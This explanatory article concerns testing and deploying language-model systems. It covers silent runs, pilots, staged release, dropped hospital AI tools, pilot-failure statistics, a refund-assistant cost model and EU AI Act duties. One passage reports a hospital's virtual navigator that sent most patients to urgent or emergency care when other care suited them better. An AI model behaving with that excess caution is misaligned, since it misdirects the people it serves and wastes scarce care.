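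Systems built on language models can also do worse on live cases. In *An agentic AI system enhances clinical detection of immune-related adverse events*, Gallifant, Chen and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4.1-mini to search doctors' notes for six side effects of cancer immunotherapy. They measured performance with F1, which combines the share of flagged events that are real with the share of real events that are flagged. A perfect score is 1. For current side effects, the system scored 0.92 on 263 past notes and 0.72 on 884 new notes in a three-month silent run.

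The second score combines three kinds of label (severity, cause and certainty), so it isn't strictly comparable with the first. But the system had scored at least 0.92 on each kind of label in past notes. Gallifant and colleagues attribute the drop to changes in how doctors wrote their notes and in the mix of cases.

A silent run can also expose a badly chosen test set. *DEPLOYR*, which describes software for running models inside hospital record systems, warns that developers sometimes select past cases using facts that nobody knew at the time. The retailer would make this mistake if it tested only requests that clerks had settled without phoning the customer, because when a new request arrives, nobody knows yet whether it will need a call.

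At the refund desk, the assistant could decide every new request for a month while clerks worked as usual without seeing its decisions. The retailer shouldn't assume that the clerk is right when they disagree. Poursoltan and colleagues cite a study of hospital quality records in which human error caused nearly half of the disagreements between AI and staff. If the assistant and the clerks disagreed on 6% of routine requests, and the clerks were wrong in half of those cases, the disagreements would show a 3% error rate for the assistant, not 6%. A manager should therefore review the disagreements and a sample of the agreements, in case both were wrong.

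### What silent runs miss

Nobody acts on the system's output during a silent run, so the run can't show whether the system leaves anyone better off. A silent run is also a poor test of conversation, because the customer answers the clerk's questions rather than the ones the assistant would have asked.

Calling a trial a "silent run" guarantees little about its quality. Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026) reports on a worldwide review that found no formal guidelines for such trials. Some trials used measures with no clinical use, and others gave no details of how the model performed in the clinic. A buyer whose vendor mentions a successful silent run should ask what it measured and where it took place.

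### Pilots with and without a comparison group

A pilot without a comparison group mainly measures use. *Implementation of large language models in electronic health records* describes a one-month pilot in which 64% of the 28 physicians used the system daily. The hospital then released the system to everyone, and 1,028 people used it. The study was designed to measure adoption rather than patients' health, and it showed that doctors found the tool worth using.

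Other pilot results are harder to interpret. Duke Cancer Institute is extending an AI voice agent for its nurse triage line to all eight of its North Carolina locations. The pilot cut the share of calls that went directly to triage nurses by nearly two-thirds, according to *Duke Cancer Institute to roll out AI agent to nurse triage line* (Hughes, 2026). That may save nurses a lot of time, but the share would also fall if the agent kept urgent callers from reaching a nurse. A hospital could check for this by comparing how long urgent callers waited for a nurse, and how many went to the emergency department, with and without the agent.

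Gallifant and colleagues followed their silent run with a randomised comparison. Seventeen research staff reviewed 20 notes, some with the system's help and some without. The median time per note fell 43.5%, from 428 to 242 seconds. With help, staff also gave completely correct labels more often (odds ratio 1.45, 95% confidence interval 1.01 to 2.08), although their accuracy on severity alone showed no clear change. They also agreed with each other far more, but this is weaker evidence because people who see the same draft may agree on its mistakes.

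This result shows the risk of stopping too early. A score of 0.72 would be poor for a system working alone, but the system saved time for staff who checked its output.

The retailer's pilot could randomly assign routine requests to the assistant or to clerks, then count how many customers contact the shop again within a month. With 1,000 customers in each group, the pilot would have a better than 80% chance of detecting a rise in repeat contacts from 8% to 12%. Detecting a rise to 10% would take about 3,200 in each group, or most of a month's routine requests. The pilot would also measure the clerks' error rate, which the assistant has to beat or at least approach.

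### Staged release

Some failures are too rare for a pilot to catch. If the assistant sends one customer in 5,000 another person's details, a pilot with 1,000 requests has an 18% chance of including such a case. Running the assistant on all routine requests raises the chance to 75% over one month and 98.5% over three. Other failures depend on volume, like the slow replies at Penda Health when many officers used its tool at once.

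The retailer might give the assistant 10% of routine requests at first, 50% after a month, and then all of them. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends setting the stopping criteria for a limited rollout in advance. These are easier to agree on before anyone has spent money on the release or promised savings to the board. The retailer also has to be able to switch the assistant off the same day, so it must keep enough clerks to take back the work.

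An organisation with several sites can release a system to them at different times and compare the sites that have it with those still waiting. This takes little extra effort if the organisation would have staggered the release anyway.

### AI tools that hospitals dropped

*The pilot we killed* (Bruce, October 2026) reported that Nebraska Medicine had ended a pilot of an AI tool for its cancer registry after accuracy peaked near 80%. Researchers and health authorities rely on cancer registries, which are databases of diagnoses and treatments that staff compile from medical records.

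Whether 80% accuracy is useful depends partly on whether it is measured per entry or per record. If 80% of entries are correct, and each record has ten entries with independent errors, only about 11% of records would be free of mistakes, and staff would have to check almost everything. If 80% of whole records are correct, and the tool can identify the doubtful fifth, staff could check only those. Otherwise they would have to check every record, and the tool might save very little time.

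Nebraska Medicine did not stop the pilot out of a general distrust of AI. In March 2026, healthsystemCIO's *Nebraska Medicine’s Hasselberg Says Foundation Models Have Leveled the Playing Field* reported that the hospital system had built and deployed 25 generative AI tools of its own. Language tools can also be useful to a registry. *Bridging AI Innovation and Healthcare Needs* (2025) describes how British Columbia's cancer registry has used several to extract and classify information, and it advises starting from a clear business objective rather than from technical accuracy alone.

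Other hospitals dropped tools for quite different reasons. Becker's Hospital Review's *The AI tools that health systems retired in ‘25* gives several examples:

- Baptist Health South Florida dropped a virtual navigator that guided patients to the right kind of care. Fewer than 100 patients a month used it, and nine times out of ten it pointed them to urgent or emergency care although something else would have suited them better.
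- FMOL Health in Louisiana cancelled a billing tool before it went live, because installing it was far more complex than the vendor had said.
- City of Hope in California stopped using a commercial documentation tool over security and privacy concerns and built its own.
- Nationwide Children's Hospital in Ohio relaunched its service desk chatbot after the option to leave the chatbot failed.

Test cases with agreed answers could have exposed the navigator's excessive caution before any patient used it, but only a pilot could have shown that patients would ignore it. The billing tool needed neither, because trying to connect it was enough to reveal its problem.

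A hospital can also drop a tool that works. Bruce (2026), in *8 healthcare AI tools CIOs regret buying*, reports that some tools became redundant when Epic, a large supplier of medical records software, offered similar features. Better testing would not have prevented this.

John Muir Health in California has continued pilots despite poor adoption and disappointing results, because the vendors keep improving the products. This may prove to be the right decision, since models have improved quickly. But a pilot with no end date can take up staff time for years, so the hospital should decide in advance what improvement it expects and by when.

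### What the figures on failed pilots measure

The best-known figure, that 95% of AI pilots fail, comes from *The GenAI Divide* (2025), a report by Project NANDA at MIT. The report drew on interviews at 52 organisations, survey answers from 153 senior leaders and a review of more than 300 public AI projects. About 60% of organisations had looked into AI tools built for a particular task, 20% had piloted one, and 5% had put one into successful use. The report counted a tool as successful if users or executives reported a marked and lasting effect on productivity or profit.

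The 95% therefore includes all the organisations that never ran a pilot. Among those that did, about one in four succeeded (5% out of 20%). For general-purpose chatbots, the report says 50% of organisations ran a pilot and 40% put them into use, or four in five of those that ran one. The research dates from the first half of 2025, used a small sample and measured success by people's impressions. NANDA develops technology for AI agents, so it has an interest in the conclusion that current tools fall short.

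Deloitte's 25% is often presented misleadingly too. The text of The News International's *Only 25% of enterprise AI pilots reach production, Deloitte finds* (2026) contradicts its headline. According to the text, Deloitte polled more than 3,000 executives, and fewer than a quarter said their company had moved 40% or more of its pilots into production. The figure is therefore a share of companies, not of pilots. If a quarter of companies had reached 40%, and every company ran the same number of pilots, the share of pilots in production could be between 10% and 55%.

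McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* reports that 37% of companies see any effect of AI on operating profit, a share that has stayed flat. The people surveyed answer for their whole company, and many useful projects are too small to register at that level. The refund assistant, limited to routine requests, could gain the retailer about $225,000 a year. If the retailer's operating profit were $100 million, this gain would be about 0.2% of it, and an executive could honestly report no effect. But some of the 37% may credit AI with gains that had other causes.

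*Healthcare struggles to scale AI past pilot stage* (Hughes, 2026) reports that nearly 60% of the healthcare executives in a Google Cloud survey had run into problems with integration and deployment. Google sells services in this market. The survey covered difficulties rather than results, and a company that had problems may also have solved them.

None of these figures distinguishes a pilot that failed to test anything from one that tested a system properly and found it unfit. If a $30,000 pilot stops the retailer from losing $17,600 a month, it pays for itself in under two months, but the surveys would still count it as a failure. A company whose pilots all reach production may be choosing its pilots well or ignoring bad results.

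### The retailer's decision

The retailer can now decide whether to let the assistant pay refunds without a clerk's approval. A correct decision saves $4 of staff time, after the vendor's fee. A wrong one costs $40 on average in money paid out, complaints and lost customers. If the assistant decides a share *p* of requests correctly, the average gain per request is

4*p* − 40(1 − *p*) = 44*p* − 40

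This is zero at *p* = 40/44, or 90.9%, so the assistant has to be right ten times for every mistake to break even.

At the vendor's 95.5%, it would gain the retailer about $20,000 a month on 10,000 requests. At 86.9%, the figure for the retailer's own mix of requests, it would lose about $17,600. The loss comes entirely from exceptions and disputes:

| Kind of request | Requests a month | Success rate | Gain per request | Gain a month |
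|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 7,000 | 97% | $2.68 | $18,760 |
| Exception to policy | 2,000 | 70% | −$9.20 | −$18,400 |
| Dispute | 1,000 | 50% | −$18.00 | −$18,000 |
| All requests | 10,000 | 86.9% | −$1.76 | −$17,640 |

If the assistant handles only routine requests, the gain is about $18,800, nearly as much as the vendor's figure implied for the whole desk. This requires sorting the requests first, and some will end up in the wrong place. If 5% of exceptions and disputes reach the assistant, the gain falls to about $16,900. Just over half of them would have to reach the assistant before the gain disappeared.

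The 97% success rate is also uncertain. If it came from 100 routine test cases, its 95% Wilson interval runs from about 91.5% to 99%, which puts the monthly gain between about $2,000 and $25,000. A silent run in which managers checked 2,000 routine decisions would narrow the range for the gain to roughly $16,000 to $21,000, if the success rate stayed at 97%.

The $40 per mistake is a guess that the retailer should check against its complaints. At $20 per mistake, using the assistant for everything would gain about $8,600 a month instead of losing money. Limiting it to routine requests would still gain more, about $23,000 a month. Including exceptions would be worthwhile only if a mistake cost less than $9.33, and including disputes only if it cost less than $4.

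The calculation leaves out clerks' mistakes, which biases it against the assistant. If clerks get 2% of routine requests wrong and each mistake costs $40, having the assistant handle routine requests instead also saves $5,600 a month.

On these figures the retailer should begin a staged release for routine requests and leave the rest to clerks.

### Harms to keep out of the average

Some harms shouldn't be weighed against a deployment's benefits at all. If the assistant gives a customer's new address to a violent former partner, a few thousand correct refunds don't make up for it. The same is true if it refuses refunds that the law guarantees, or if a medical chatbot tells someone having a stroke to wait. These harms fall on different people from those who benefit, and money may not repair the damage.

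The sum can even have the wrong sign. If a customer is wrongly refused $30 and gives up without complaining, the error costs the retailer nothing that month, and an accountant might record the $30 it keeps as a saving.

Errors may also fall mainly on one group. At a 97% success rate, the assistant makes 210 mistakes a month on routine requests. If 150 of them affect the 700 customers who write in a second language, the error rate is 21% for those customers and about 1% for everyone else. The average gain would be the same if the mistakes were spread evenly.

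The retailer should give each such harm its own limit, and the system has to stay within all of them however much money it makes. Testing can't prove that a harm never happens. Even 10,000 requests without a disclosure would rule out only rates above about 3 in 10,000, and a rate that low could still mean two disclosures a month on routine requests. If even one case is unacceptable, the retailer needs a safeguard that doesn't depend on the model, such as denying the assistant access to other customers' files.

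### What should reopen the decision

A decision to deploy applies to the system and setting as they were tested. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* points out that model providers release new versions, organisations edit their prompts, and the documents a system relies on change. *Agentic AI workflows in anatomic pathology* adds that interfaces and permissions change too. After any of these changes, the owner should consider testing again.

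How much testing the retailer should repeat depends on what changed. When a vendor replaces the model, the retailer should run the whole test set on both versions and then run the new one silently beside the old. To do this, it needs a contract that guarantees advance notice and the right to stay on the old version for a while. When the retailer changes its return period, it can begin by retesting the requests that the new rule affects.

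Changes in users are harder to notice, because nobody announces them. The retailer could have a manager check 200 randomly chosen routine decisions each month and reconsider the deployment if 12 or more are wrong. An assistant that is still right 97% of the time would trigger this rule by chance in about 2% of months. One whose success rate had fallen to 90%, just below break-even, would trigger it in about 98% of months.

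In medicine, a model's accuracy score can fall because the model is working. Poursoltan and colleagues give the example of a model that flags high-risk patients. If doctors then prevent the predicted harm, the model's predictions look less accurate, although the patients are better off. A hospital would be wrong to withdraw the model on that evidence. To interpret the score, the hospital needs to know what doctors did after each alert.

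Staff may also stop checking the AI's drafts. Where clerks approve each refund, a fall in corrections could mean better drafts or less attention, and Poursoltan and colleagues warn that it may be impossible to tell which from the records alone. The retailer can test this by adding 40 deliberately wrong drafts to the queue and blocking payment on any that a clerk approves. Clerks who notice three-quarters of mistakes would catch about 30. If they catch only 10, the retailer no longer has the human check it relied on when it decided to deploy.

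Organisations should also reconsider a decision not to deploy when a better model becomes available. A hospital that stopped a pilot when the model scored 80% on exceptions can repeat the test in an afternoon with a new model, which might reach 91%, if it has kept the cases and the answers. *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a review of research on medical AI in use, found many recommendations about monitoring and retiring models, but little direct evidence of how organisations do it.

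### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act requires some of these steps for uses it classes as high-risk, including recruitment, the triage of emergency patients and many medical devices. Refund decisions in a shop are not normally among them. The main duty for an ordinary customer service chatbot is to make sure people know they are dealing with an AI. This duty has applied since 2 August 2026.

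For high-risk systems, much depends on the intended purpose, which is the use the provider (the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name) intends for it, including the specific context and conditions. Under the Act, sales material, promotional statements and instructions all count in establishing this purpose, so a vendor's demonstration could help define what the vendor has to support.

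The provider must test the system before putting it on the market, against measures and thresholds that it has set beforehand and that suit the intended purpose. The Act allows tests in real-world conditions before then, but does not require them for every system. For uses such as recruitment, a provider that wants to run such a test normally needs:

- a plan approved by the national authority
- the informed consent of the people taking part
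- a way to reverse or disregard the system's output
- an end date within six months, which it can extend once by another six

After the sale, the provider has to collect data on how the system performs and report serious incidents. An employer or hospital that uses the system must follow the instructions, assign competent people to oversee it, monitor it and keep its logs for at least six months. If it has reason to think the system poses a risk, it must suspend use and tell the provider. An employer that uses a general-purpose chatbot to rank job applicants may itself become the provider, with all the provider's duties.

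Lawmakers set 2 August 2026 as the start date for most of the EU AI Act's high-risk rules. In May 2026, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Because the dates have already changed once, a company should check the current text of the Act before planning around them.

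Wang and colleagues argue that law should target uses and their effects, because a model's size or the computing power behind it poorly predicts the harm it may do in a particular job. The high-risk rules largely follow that approach, but they leave the choice of thresholds mostly to the provider, who doesn't know how many missed emergencies or wrongly rejected applicants a given hospital or employer can accept.
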